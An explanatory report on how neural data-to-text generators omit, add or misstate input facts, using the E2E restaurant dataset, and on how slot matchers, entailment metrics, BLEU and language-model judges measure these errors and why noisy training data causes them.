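# Omission and misrepresentation in neural text generation, and decoding methods that keep output faithful to its input

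## What does it mean for generated text to omit or misrepresent its input?

Data-to-text generation turns structured data, such as a database record, into sentences. In a spoken dialogue system that recommends restaurants, one component selects what to tell the user at each turn, and another, the generator, puts that content into English. Since about 2015, researchers have mostly built the generator as a neural network and trained it on pairs of data and text. These networks produce fluent text, but they also leave facts out, add facts that are not in the data, and misstate some of the given facts.

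The usual input in dialogue work is a meaning representation (MR), an unordered list of slots with their values. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, introduced the best-known collection. Crowd workers wrote some 50,000 short restaurant descriptions for it, each from an MR of three to eight slots. Researchers still use it, as *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) illustrates. One of its MRs, which Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, chose as their illustration, describes a place called Cotto. Its seven slots, in no particular order, are:

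name[Cotto], area[riverside], near[The Portland Arms], eatType[coffee shop], food[English], priceRange[less than £20], customerRating[low]

The table gives one accurate text for this MR and four faulty ones.

| Error | Text | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cotto is a riverside coffee shop near The Portland Arms. It serves English food for less than £20 and has a low customer rating. | |
| Omission | Cotto is a riverside coffee shop near The Portland Arms. It serves English food and has a low customer rating. | The price is missing. |
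| Addition | Cotto is a family-friendly riverside coffee shop near The Portland Arms. It serves English food for less than £20 and has a low customer rating. | The MR has no slot about families. |
| Substitution | Cotto is a coffee shop in the city centre near The Portland Arms. It serves English food for less than £20 and has a low customer rating. | The area has the wrong value. |
| Repetition | Cotto is a riverside coffee shop near The Portland Arms. It serves English food for less than £20, has a low customer rating and is by the river. | The area comes twice. |

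Reed, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Mistakes*, use the same four types of error but call an omission a deletion and an addition a hallucination. Their example of a repetition has "good ambiance" in one sentence and "good decor" in the next, both for the slot decor, so a repetition can use different wording. It can also give the same slot conflicting values, as in one system's description of a "family-friendly restaurant that is not family-friendly". Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) quote this description in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, their report on a competition built around the E2E dataset.

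Substitutions tend to be plausible. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Generation for Spoken Dialogue via Deep Syntax Trees and Strings*, Dušek and Jurčíček (2016) found that their generator wrote "Italian" where the input had French, or "riverside area" where it had city centre. The generator used the more common item whether or not it was relevant.

*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) gives a more exact definition based on logical entailment, in which a text is correct if it mentions all the input facts and only those. The text omits nothing if it entails every input fact, and adds nothing if the facts together entail it. The text about the city centre fails both tests, since it does not entail that Cotto is by the river and the MR does not entail that Cotto is in the centre. This is why some researchers count a substitution as two errors.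 The text with the repetition passes both tests, and papers differ on whether to count repetition in the slot error rate (errors divided by the number of slots in the input).

### How a sequence-to-sequence model produces a sentence

The generators in question are mostly sequence-to-sequence models. Such a model has two parts: an encoder, which turns the input into a series of numerical vectors, and a decoder, which produces the text one token at a time. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) Write x for the MR and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the text. The model assigns the whole text a probability that is a product of next-token probabilities:

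P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

Training raises the probability of each next token in the human-written texts. The decoder receives the correct previous token during training, but when generating text it receives only the previous token it produced itself.

Attention connects the encoder and decoder. In the model that Reed and colleagues describe, the encoder produces one vector for each slot and its value. At every step, the decoder computes a weight for each vector, with the weights summing to 1, and uses the weighted average to predict the next word. When it predicts "riverside", most of the weight should ideally be on the area slot. But this calculation does not ensure that every slot receives substantial weight at some step. Dušek and colleagues note in their competition report that training does not explicitly teach a plain model to attend to each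 slot exactly once, and that such a model cannot control whether it has expressed them all.

Given these probabilities, some procedure still has to choose the words. This is decoding. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts alive instead. Suppose that the text so far is "Cotto is a" and the beam holds two candidates (all the numbers here are invented):

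1. The model gives "cheap" a probability of 0.5, "riverside" 0.4 and "small" 0.1. The search keeps "cheap" and "riverside".
2. After "cheap", the model gives "coffee" 0.5 and "English" 0.3, so these continuations score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. After "riverside" it gives "coffee" 0.9, for a score of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The search keeps "riverside coffee" (0.36) and "cheap coffee" (0.25).

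Greedy decoding would have chosen "cheap" at the first step and missed the better pair. Real systems work the same way as this example but use wider beams (Reed and colleagues keep five candidates) and add the logarithms of probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. Beam search finds texts to which the model assigns a higher probability, but these are more faithful only to the extent that the model assigns higher probabilities to faithful texts.

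The text ends when the decoder picks the end token, a special symbol it can choose at any step instead of a word. The probability of this token, like that of any other, depends on the input and the words so far. No rule prevents the decoder from picking it before the text includes Cotto's price.

Many of these systems also rely on delexicalisation, which replaces slot values with placeholders before training and puts the values back afterwards. The decoder might produce "X-name is a riverside coffee shop near X-near", and a program then fills in Cotto and The Portland Arms. The model doesn't have to learn thousands of restaurant names, and a program can find missing or surplus placeholders by exact matching. This works only for values that appear word for word in the text. "Riverside" may appear as "near the river", and a yes-or-no slot such as familyFriendly has no value to copy. Wen, Gašić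 and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, report that such slots often led to errors when generators depended on exact matching. Most of the trained systems in the E2E competition that used placeholders therefore limited them to name and near, and the network generated the wording for the other slots.

### When leaving something out is not an error

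A report on a basketball game starts from a large table of statistics and should include only some of them. Summarisation also requires the generator to select, because, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, the input usually contains more than the output should. In a dialogue system, another component has already selected what the user should hear, so if it passes on seven facts about Cotto, the generator should state all seven.

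Text omits something only if it leaves out a fact it was required to include, and definitions of omission do not always specify which facts are required. *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024), a study of text generated from RDF triples (facts in the form subject, predicate, object), defines an omission as a failure to mention "important information present in the input". Under this definition, whether a missing fact counts as an omission depends on whether it is important. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) examines existing classifications of hallucination and omission in data-to-text generation as evidence that researchers are still unclear about how to evaluate generated text, and proposes a logic-based synthesis of them.

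Novikova and colleagues have described omissions in the E2E dataset in two ways. In 2017 they wrote that they had asked workers to express all the useful information and had let them skip values the workers thought unimportant, and they presented learning what to leave out as one of the dataset's challenges. Two years later, in the competition report, the same three researchers said the instruction was to express everything, with no penalty for skipping, and treated the gaps as noise. Leaving the word "restaurant" out of a human-written text is a choice under the first description and a mistake under the second. The second seems right for a system that has to pass on what it has been given, and most later work on the dataset adopts it.

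### Contradicting the input and going beyond it

Additions and substitutions both put unsupported content into the text, but they differ in whether the input contradicts it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call content that contradicts the source intrinsic hallucination, and content that the source neither supports nor contradicts extrinsic hallucination. In their dialogue example, the MR describes a moderately priced hotel, the Pickwick. A text that puts the hotel in a high price range contradicts the MR, while one that places it in San Diego adds information that isn't in the MR.

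Content of the second kind may well be true, and perhaps Cotto does welcome families. Li and colleagues cite work on summarisation in which more than half of the hallucinated entities were consistent with world knowledge, and some of these could give a reader useful background. Such additions are much less acceptable in data-to-text generation, because the generator has no evidence about families at Cotto and a user with small children will take the sentence as a statement from the restaurant database.

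The distinction between the two kinds also depends on the slot. In the E2E categories, a coffee shop by the river is not in the city centre, so a text that places it there contradicts the MR. But if the text puts Cotto near Café Adriatic instead of The Portland Arms, a program that compares slots will record a wrong value for near, even though Cotto could be near both. Strictly, the text has omitted one landmark and added another, without contradicting the MR. Some MRs in BAGEL, an older restaurant dataset, do have two values for near.

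Annotators need rules for such cases. The guidelines in *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) separate invented information from information that directly contradicts the input triples, and they count an invention as a reasonable inference if the human reference text also contains it. The meanings of the terms are also shifting. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older sense of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but *Dehallucinating Parallel Context Extension for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) uses "extrinsic" to mean not grounded in the training data or world knowledge, and uses a different term for errors against the supplied text. "Addition" and "substitution" are safer terms because they refer only to the input.

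### An addition shows at once, an omission only at the end

A decoder that writes from left to right never takes a word back. Let M be the set of slot values that the text must express, and let E be the set that it has expressed so far. As the text grows, E can gain members but cannot lose any. Once E contains something outside M, every possible continuation contains it too. After "Cotto is a family-friendly", the damage is done, and the only remedy is to abandon that candidate for another. (The text could go on to deny it, like the restaurant above that was and was not family-friendly, but this hardly helps.)

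By contrast, a gap between M and E becomes an omission error only when the decoder picks the end token, because any later word may supply what is missing. For example, "Cotto is a riverside coffee shop near The Portland Arms." lacks the food, the price and the rating, but it is also the first sentence of the accurate text in the table.

A check on partial texts can catch an addition within a word or two, though not always, because a value can take several words and "in the city" might still lead somewhere harmless. The same check cannot establish that a partial text has omitted something; at most it can estimate whether the missing slots are still likely to come. This difference shapes the methods, including how Wen and colleagues train their generator. The network carries a vector with entries for the slots still to be expressed and shrinks those entries as the words appear. The penalty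 for unexpressed slots applies to whatever remains at the last word, because the same penalty at the fifth word would count the price as missing when the sentence had not reached it yet.

### Why the errors are easy to miss, and what they cost

Every faulty text in the table, except perhaps the last, reads well, and nobody could tell that anything was wrong without seeing the MR. Fluency and faithfulness can differ widely, as they did in the E2E competition. Raters who saw only the text ranked SHEFF2, a plain sequence-to-sequence model, first of 21 systems for naturalness. Other raters, who also saw the MR, judged overall quality and placed SHEFF2 in the bottom group. Dušek and colleagues had crowd workers compare SHEFF2's outputs with the MRs, and only 26% of the outputs covered the input perfectly.

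People can be lenient even when they can see the MR. For a shorter MR that again described Cotto as a coffee shop, SHEFF2 produced "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers." One rater ranked this last of five but still gave it 82 points, against 100 for the best. The competition used only the order of the scores, so the 82 is weak evidence, but it suggests that the rater did not think the sentence was useless.

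Like the naturalness raters, the user of a dialogue system sees only the text. If the price is missing, the user may ask for it, which takes an extra turn, or may choose another place. If the area is wrong, the user goes to the wrong part of town. These errors also cause problems inside the system, which has to keep a record of the conversation, called the dialogue state. *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (2025) explains that this record often covers the dialogue history and the common ground between the speakers. The tracker in *Robust Dialogue State Tracking with Weak Supervision and Sparse Data* (2022) keeps a memory of the slot values that the system has just told the user. When the user accepts one without naming it ("yes, that area is fine"), the tracker copies the value from this memory into the dialogue state.

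Suppose the memory takes its values from the MR, where the area is riverside, but the generator has written "city centre". The user agrees to the city centre, the system records riverside, and the mismatch carries into every later turn.

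## How are these errors counted, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Papers on data-to-text generation usually condense these errors into one number, the slot error rate (SER), but they disagree about what goes into it. In 2015 Wen and colleagues counted missing and redundant slots:

SER = (missing + redundant) / slots in the input

In their 2019 study of noisy training data, Dušek and colleagues gave wrong values a term of their own:

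SER = (added + missing + wrong value) / slots in the input

One of the crowd-written texts for the Cotto MR shows the difference. It begins "Cotto is a coffee shop that serves English food in the city centre", and a second sentence gives the landmark and the low rating. The text omits the price, one of the MR's seven slots, and gives the area as the city centre instead of riverside. The second formula counts one missing slot and one wrong value, so the SER is 2/7, or 29%. The first formula has no term for a wrong value. If we apply it to slot-value pairs, riverside counts as missing and city centre as redundant. Together with the missing price, that makes three errors, and the SER is 3/7, or 43%.

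Wen and colleagues did not need the extra term because their program looked for placeholders, which can't have the wrong value. But the program could not check slots without placeholders, such as yes-or-no slots or those for which the user had no preference. A third definition, from Juraska and Walker's *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021), counts missed, incorrect and repeated mentions, so a text that says twice that Cotto is by the river has an error.

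Even with a fixed formula, the error rate depends on the program that applies it. For MultiWOZ, a dialogue dataset covering seven domains, Juraska and Walker give two error rates for the same outputs. They compare two pretrained models, T5-small and BART-base, using greedy decoding. T5-small makes slightly fewer errors than BART-base by one count (1.15% against 1.18%) but more by the other (1.36% against 1.17%). The error rate also depends on the test set. TGen, the generator of Dušek and Jurčíček, had an SER of 0.12% on the original E2E test set and 0.87% on a corrected version of it, with the same training data and checking script.

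Two published SERs are comparable only if they use the same formula, checking program and test set. In practice, this mostly means comparing rows of the same table. A 2015 figure from Wen and colleagues, for example, is barely comparable with a 2021 figure from Juraska and Walker.

### How a slot matcher works, and how often it is wrong

The checking program is usually a slot matcher, a set of hand-written text patterns for each slot and value. It runs every pattern over the text, lists the slots it finds and compares them with the MR. Dušek and colleagues tuned their patterns on the first 500 examples of the E2E development set. One worker called Cotto "cheap" and "one-star", and the script correctly matched these to a price of less than £20 and a low rating. Another wrote "a price range of £20", but no pattern matched this, so the script recorded the price as missing.

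To find out how common such mistakes are, they checked the script by hand on 200 human-written texts. The script's own SER was 4.2%, but it made at least one mistake on 39 of the texts, a much larger share, because each text has several slots. On 400 texts generated by TGen, they found only 2 mistakes.

The difference comes from the wording. A neural generator tends to use the phrases that were most common in its training data, which a pattern writer covers first, whereas people also use wordings such as "one-star". All 400 texts came from versions of one generator with a limited repertoire, so the good result may not carry over to a large language model, which can phrase a low rating in many more ways.

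The script's two mistakes in 400 texts amount to about 0.07% of slots, which is small but not negligible when systems make almost no errors. Two versions of TGen with the same cleaned training data had SERs of 0.12% and 0.03%. That gap is about as large as the script's error rate, so it is very weak evidence about which version is better.

Juraska and Walker spent dozens of hours on the rules of their matcher, which they call a slot aligner, and tested it on three datasets. Two annotators went through every error that it had reported for one model per dataset and decided whether the error was real:

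| Dataset | Reported errors | Share that were real | SER by the aligner | SER by hand, on a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO (video games) | 38 | 97.4% | 2.77% | 2.19% ± 1.55 |
| E2E (restaurants) | 173 | 100% | 3.98% | 3.91% ± 1.73 |
| MultiWOZ (seven domains) | 176 | 94.9% | 1.19% | 1.35% ± 0.91 |

The third column gives the aligner's precision, which shows that false alarms are rare but does not measure how many errors the aligner missed. The last column includes those errors, because annotators labelled samples of 63 to 290 texts for all types of error. The annotators' rates are close to the aligner's, but the margins of error are wide, so the true rate on MultiWOZ could be almost twice what the aligner reported.

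The false alarms that Juraska and Walker describe involve negation. For a game that is not on Steam, a model wrote "I really wish it was available on Steam", and the aligner classified this as a claim that the game was available.

### Checking by entailment

Someone has to write new patterns for every new domain. To avoid this, Dušek and Kasner, in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, use a general model of entailment. The model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives a probability to each of three possibilities: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. They used an existing model, RoBERTa, that others had already trained on this task, and did not train it on restaurant texts. The check has three steps:

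1. A template turns each input fact into a sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub" or "Blue Spice is located in the riverside". If no specific template exists, a general one will do: "The [predicate] of [subject] is [object]".
2. To look for omissions, the generated text becomes the premise and each fact sentence in turn becomes the hypothesis. If entailment is not the most probable of the three outcomes, the text has omitted that fact.
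3. To look for additions, all the fact sentences together become the premise and the generated text becomes the hypothesis. If entailment is not the most probable outcome, the text contains something that the facts do not support.

Suppose the two facts above are the input and the text invites the reader to bring children to Blue Spice in the riverside area. In step 2, the model gives entailment a probability of 0.97 for the area but only 0.04 for the pub, so the pub is missing. In step 3, it gives entailment a probability of 0.11 because the input doesn't mention children, so the verdict is both an omission and an addition.

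Step 3 gives one result for the whole text and does not count the additions. The metric also can't distinguish a substitution from an unrelated omission and addition. So it can sort texts into four classes (correct, omission, addition, both) but can't produce an SER.

On outputs from the E2E competition, the metric agreed with the slot-matching script about whether a text was correct in 93.3% of cases. On WebNLG, a dataset of RDF triples and texts, it agreed with crowd workers in 77.5%. These figures probably understate its accuracy, because when Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset, they sided with the metric in 45 of the E2E cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases. Crowd workers had tended to give accurate texts low scores for bad grammar or poor organisation. Dušek and Kasner also report that the crowd ratings of accuracy in the E2E competition overestimated the number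 of errors, so the figure of 26% perfect outputs for SHEFF2 is probably too low.

Expert labels are a better standard. The table shows how often three checkers correctly classified texts as accurate or faulty. The first is an aligner that Juraska and others published in 2018.

| Checker | Human-written E2E texts | TGen's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Slot aligner of 2018 | 76.5% | 100% |
| E2E slot-matching script | 88.5% | 99.5% |
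| Entailment metric | 70.0% | 97.8% |

All three do worse on human writing, so the problem isn't specific to pattern matching. For example, the entailment model did not accept "cheap" as meaning "less than £20". But it caught additions such as "with full service", which the script ignored because no E2E slot covers them. A slot matcher finds only the additions someone anticipated. For a generator that invents freely, I expect this limitation to matter more than the two points of accuracy that the entailment metric loses in the last column.

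### Why word overlap misses the errors

The most common automatic score for generated text, BLEU, measures something else. It takes all sequences of one to four words in the output, computes what share of them also occur in human-written reference texts, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Take the accurate text about Cotto from the first table of this report as the only reference, and ignore punctuation and capitals. Three other texts then get these scores (1 is a perfect match):

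| Text | Faithful? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The reference with "low" changed to "high" | No | 0.90 |
| The reference without "for less than £20" | No | 0.75 |
| "For less than £20 you can eat English food at Cotto, a poorly rated coffee shop by the river near The Portland Arms." | Yes | 0.24 |

A wrong rating changes one of 24 words, while an accurate paraphrase changes most of the longer word sequences. Real evaluations are less extreme, because they use several references for each meaning representation and compute the score over a whole test set. But the references in E2E also have omissions, so an output that leaves out the price may match one of them very well.

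Published results also show that BLEU does not reliably reflect these errors. When Dušek and colleagues trained TGen on corrected data, its SER on the original test set fell from 4.27% to 0.12%, while its BLEU score went from 66.41 to 66.24. Judged by BLEU alone, the correction would seem useless or slightly harmful. In Juraska and Walker's experiments with T5-small on MultiWOZ, greedy decoding had the best BLEU score of four decoding methods but also the highest SER.

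Some evidence favours overlap scores. On WebNLG, the rank correlation with crowd ratings of accuracy was about 0.63 for the entailment metric, 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, another overlap score. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the overlap scores measure accuracy, since the same raters also penalised clumsy language and both scores need human-written references. Overlap can still help to separate good texts from very bad ones, but it is no use for finding one wrong slot in an otherwise good text, which is the usual case here.

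### Language models as judges

Newer checkers are language models, trained for the task or just prompted. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to decide whether a document supports a claim. It averaged 86.4 across 12 test sets, from summarisation to dialogue, on macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1. Checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with the small model and $15.30 with the large one.

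Such a detector can find additions and substitutions, but it would pass a text that merely omits Cotto's price, because the omission adds no unsupported claim. To find the omission, the detector would have to work in reverse, as the entailment metric does, and check whether the text supports each input fact. The 12 test sets don't measure how well this reverse check would work.

Other judges mark the exact words that are wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues had models and crowd workers do this for generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The strongest models agreed with the crowd workers about as well as two people agreed with each other, at a cost of $3.60 per thousand texts instead of $500. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers judged only 45.3% of the 108 human annotations they checked to be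 fully correct. For the models, the figure was 49.5% of 216 annotations, half of which came from a separate task on propaganda. Some models flagged rounded numbers as misleading, and some wrongly stated that wind speed data was missing.

In *OpeNLGauge*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025) got better results by combining five open-weight models with a sixth that merges their findings. On basketball reports, experts accepted 83% of the marked passages as errors, but only 63% of the explanations. The two studies used different tasks and criteria, and the 83% figure doesn't measure how many errors the models missed.

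Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself. Researchers have marked errors in this way for longer in translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that when people marked which words in a translation were wrong, their agreement with each other reached an F1 of at most 0.51, where 1 is complete agreement. Models mostly agreed with people even less and had particular trouble with rare types of error.

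Omissions fit this method less well, because there are no words to mark. For this reason, Kasner and colleagues recommend combining it with another method. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, a 2026 paper, uses a separate prompt to have the judge look only for missing content. For descriptions of Wikidata entities, leaving out any input fact counts as an omission. For ice hockey reports and weather forecasts, only leaving out an important fact counts, and the judge has to decide which facts are important.

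A simpler option is to ask for a score. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had people and models rate the faithfulness of texts generated from RDF triples on a scale from 1 to 5. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, reached 0.776 on 540 texts and matched the human score exactly on 68% of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview reached 0.555 on the same texts but only 0.350 on 108 new ones. The researchers had tuned the prompt with DeepSeek on the first set, which partly explains its higher kappa there.

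Average agreement can also hide a bias that affects a particular comparison. Kimi K3, the judge the researchers chose for their main results, scored texts 0.35 points higher than people did when the input facts were true and 0.16 points higher when they were false. This would make a generator look more faithful to true inputs than to false ones even if people saw no difference. Switching to DeepSeek made the measured effect of false inputs three to four times as large. The judges also differed on kinds of error. For large generators and inputs that these generators took to be true, DeepSeek reported unsupported information in 3.2% of texts and Kimi K3 in 0.6%. Kartáč and colleagues point to earlier evidence that some model-based scores favour text written by language models, which would distort any comparison with human writing or older systems.

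For now, it seems reasonable to use a language model judge where no slot matcher exists, provided someone has compared its judgments with human labels on the same kind of text. An absolute error rate from such a judge is much less reliable than a large difference between the rates it gives for two systems.

### When the checker also chooses the output

Some systems generate several candidate texts and use a checker to pick one. If the same checker then grades the result, the system will look better than it is.

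From the start, some researchers have chosen outputs with the same error measure they later used to grade them. Wen and colleagues gave their error rate a large weight in the score used to choose among 20 candidates, then reported the same error rate as a result. One version of TGen chooses its output with the slot-matching script later used to grade it. With the original training data, it had an SER of 1.80%, compared with 4.27% for TGen with its usual reranker. Juraska and Walker also report results for candidates chosen with their aligner, but they present these results as a bound on what their own method could achieve.

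Suppose that 20% of candidates are faulty, and that a checker accepts all the good ones and, by mistake, a tenth of the faulty ones. Of every 100 candidates, it accepts 80 good and 2 faulty ones. If the system outputs only accepted candidates, the error rate falls from 20% to about 2.4%. But if the same checker is used to measure the error rate of the outputs, the result will be zero, because the remaining errors are the ones it misses.

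The accuracy checks on slot matchers don't remove this worry. The 400 texts with only 2 mistakes came from TGen with its usual reranker. Nobody had selected them for passing the script, and texts selected that way will contain disproportionately many errors that the script misses.

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in translation, which they call metric interference. They had a model produce 20 translations of each sentence and used a metric to choose one. When they chose with COMET, a neural quality score, the COMET score for English to Chinese rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. BLEU is unreliable, as the Cotto example shows, but the distortion also appeared when they compared COMET with human scores. The same problem occurred with language models as judges. When Prometheus 2 chose the Chinese to English translations,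 the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell.

Pombal and colleagues found that grading outputs with a different checker is not enough if it is similar to the one used to choose them. Metrics with similar training data and architecture score the same kinds of output highly, so choosing outputs with one can also inflate their scores on the other. By the same reasoning, a classifier trained on a slot matcher's labels would be a poor independent check on that matcher.

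The 2025 study *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* is more careful. It uses one model only to choose among candidate translations, evaluates the chosen ones with five other metrics, and adds human evaluation for one language pair.

Even a small human evaluation can settle whether an automatic error count is right. Dušek and colleagues used the same script to correct the training data and to grade the generators trained on it, so the fall in SER from 4.27% to 0.12% might have been partly circular. They therefore annotated 100 outputs from each generator by hand, without knowing which generator had produced them. They found 22 missed slots with the original training data and none with the corrected data.

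## Why do neural generators drop, add or change content?

The missed slots in that last check disappeared once the generator was trained on corrected data. Noisy data is the best-documented cause of omissions, but it can't be the only one, because generators trained on clean data still make some errors. The same trained model can also make twice as many errors with one search method as with another.

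### Noise in the training data

The crowd workers who wrote the E2E texts often strayed from the MR. For their competition report, Dušek and colleagues checked by hand a random sample of 50 pairs of MR and text from E2E and from each of two older restaurant datasets, SFRest and BAGEL:

| | E2E | SFRest | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text covers the MR exactly | 30 | 47 | 50 |
| Text lacks some content | 11 | 0 | 0 |
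| Text adds some content | 9 | 3 | 0 |

With only 50 pairs, the true share of E2E texts with missing content could be from about 13% to 35%. But the gap between E2E and BAGEL is far too large to be due to chance.

The working conditions probably explain some of this. Workers earned two cents for a page that should take about 20 seconds. Automatic checks rejected texts that were too short, contained odd characters or repeated an earlier submission, but did not check for individual slots. For a fifth of the dataset, workers saw icons on a map instead of a written MR. The icons led to more natural wording, but the difference between a restaurant and a pub is hard to draw. In many of the mismatches, workers left out the word "restaurant" when the MR had it, or wrote it when the MR did not.

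Other datasets have similar problems. In their study of noisy training data, Dušek and colleagues cite a collection of paraphrases in which only 61% of the texts had all the intended content and nothing else. They also cite a correction of MultiWOZ that changed the annotations of about 40% of the dialogue turns.

A generator learns these omissions together with the wording. Standard training, known as maximum-likelihood training, minimises this quantity, summed over all the training texts:

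L = − Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If 30% of the writers leave out the price, L is lowest when the model assigns a 30% probability to leaving it out. The formula has no term for slots, so a writer's oversight affects L in the same way as a legitimate choice of words.

One entry in the E2E competition suggests that noisy data can cause omissions even without a neural network. FORGE3 filled in templates that a program had extracted from the training texts. The slot-matching script found missing content in more than half of FORGE3's outputs. It found none in the outputs of TUDA, whose developers wrote their templates by hand. Dušek and colleagues think FORGE3 probably inherited the noise through its templates.

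### What happened when researchers corrected the data

The strongest evidence about neural generators comes from the cleaning experiment in the study of noisy data. Dušek and colleagues used a script to change the MRs to match the 42,000 training texts, rather than rewriting the texts. The slots that the script found in each text became its new MR. For example, one worker had left out Cotto's price and placed Cotto in the city centre. The new MR has no price and gives the area as city centre, so the text now matches it. The researchers also removed training examples that overlapped with the test set, which reduced the number of texts by about 20%.

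They then trained TGen on the original data, the fully corrected data and two partly corrected versions. The table gives the results for TGen without its reranker on the original test set. All figures are percentages of slots, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Missing | Added | Wrong value | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.77 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 15.94 |
| Only added slots corrected | 13.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 13.09 |
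| Only missing slots corrected | 2.26 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 2.61 |
| Fully corrected | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

Fully correcting the training data removed 94% of the errors, more than the reranker did with the original data (a slot error rate, or SER, of 4.27%). But correction didn't help a gated network in the same study, which had an SER of about 30% with either training set.

Nearly all of the improvement came from correcting the omissions. The hand-annotated outputs from TGen with its reranker showed the same pattern. Correcting only the additions left 23 missed slots, about as many as with the original data, while correcting only the omissions left 1.

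It is less clear whether TGen omits more than it adds because of its training data. Dušek and colleagues concluded that the results did not support this explanation, since correcting the omissions in the data reduced errors of both kinds. That is true of TGen with its reranker, but for the plain generator each correction mainly reduced the matching kind of error. Correcting missing slots cut omissions by 86%, while correcting added slots cut additions from 0.06% to 0.01%. On the corrected test set, where the plain generator added more, the same correction cut additions from 0.34% to 0.02%. These results fit quite well with the simple explanation that the generator reproduces the workers' omissions and additions.

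The imbalance between omissions and additions is harder to explain. In the hand-checked sample, workers added content almost as often as they left it out, yet the plain generator omits content over 200 times as often as it adds it. Part of the reason is that many MRs in the test set have all eight possible slots, and the script checks only for those eight, so it can't detect additions in these cases. The decoder's search method probably matters too, because an addition usually makes the text longer.

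Dušek and colleagues also suggest that correcting the omissions may have helped so much because it provided more complex training examples. This correction deletes slots, so each MR becomes shorter, but the set of MRs becomes more varied. The original training set has 4,862 MRs with almost nine texts each, and the fully corrected one has 8,362 MRs with about four each. A generator trained on many similar MRs with and without a price may learn better what the price slot does, even if some of the pairs are wrong.

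The researchers favour accuracy over variety as the explanation because the plain generator's SER also fell on the corrected test set, from 10.31% to 1.72%, where the MRs are more varied. This is not conclusive, because the generator with the lower SER had also trained on more varied MRs. A better test would be to put random omissions back into the corrected training texts without changing the MRs.

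### Longer inputs than in training

Meaning representations in the E2E test set have 6.91 slots on average, compared with 5.52 in the training set, and the human-written test texts are about a third longer. A generator trained mostly on shorter texts might end a long one too soon. Dušek and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of omissions but did not test it separately.

Their cleaning experiment suggests that the mismatch in length between training and test MRs might account for a few percentage points of the omissions, and that noise accounts for far more. Correcting only the missing slots shortens the training MRs and so widens the gap with the test set, but omissions still fell from 15.77% to 2.26%. Correcting only the added slots lengthens the training MRs, and omissions fell slightly, to 13.08%.

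### Common values and familiar word combinations

Substitutions need another explanation. When Dušek and Jurčíček's generator wrote "Italian" for French, the usual word had displaced the right one. Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. For a possible next word w, an input x and the words so far,

P(w | x, words so far) ∝ P(w | words so far) × P(x | w, words so far)

The first factor on the right measures how common the word is in this position, and the second measures how well it fits the input. If "Italian" follows "serves" four times as often as "French" does, "French" will be the more probable word only if it fits the input more than four times as well. A network does not calculate the two factors separately, but if its training data contained few French restaurants, it may have learned only a weak link between the slot value and the word.

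Substitutions should therefore be most common where examples are scarce, and limited evidence supports this. With the large E2E training set, plain TGen gave a wrong value for only 0.11% of slots. Juraska and Walker trained BART-large, a pretrained model, on ViGGO, which has only 6,900 examples. The model often got names wrong, for instance writing "Transportal Tycoon" for "Transport Tycoon". They suspect that the dataset was too small for a model of that size.

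Large language models also tend to produce what is common in their training data. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, cite a study in which models prompted in Arabic produced Western items, such as ravioli and whiskey, where Arab ones would have been more appropriate. The parallel with generation from an MR is loose, because an MR contains the correct value and those prompts did not. The survey sorts the causes of hallucination into data, training and inference, and allows that causes such as biased data and unstable decoding can reinforce each other.

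### Training only on correct words

During training, a model predicts each word from the human-written words before it, but during generation it predicts from the words it has already produced. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) calls this mismatch exposure bias. After one mistake, the model is continuing from text unlike any it was trained on, so it may make more mistakes. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reserves the term error propagation for this build-up of mistakes, which exposure bias may or may not cause.

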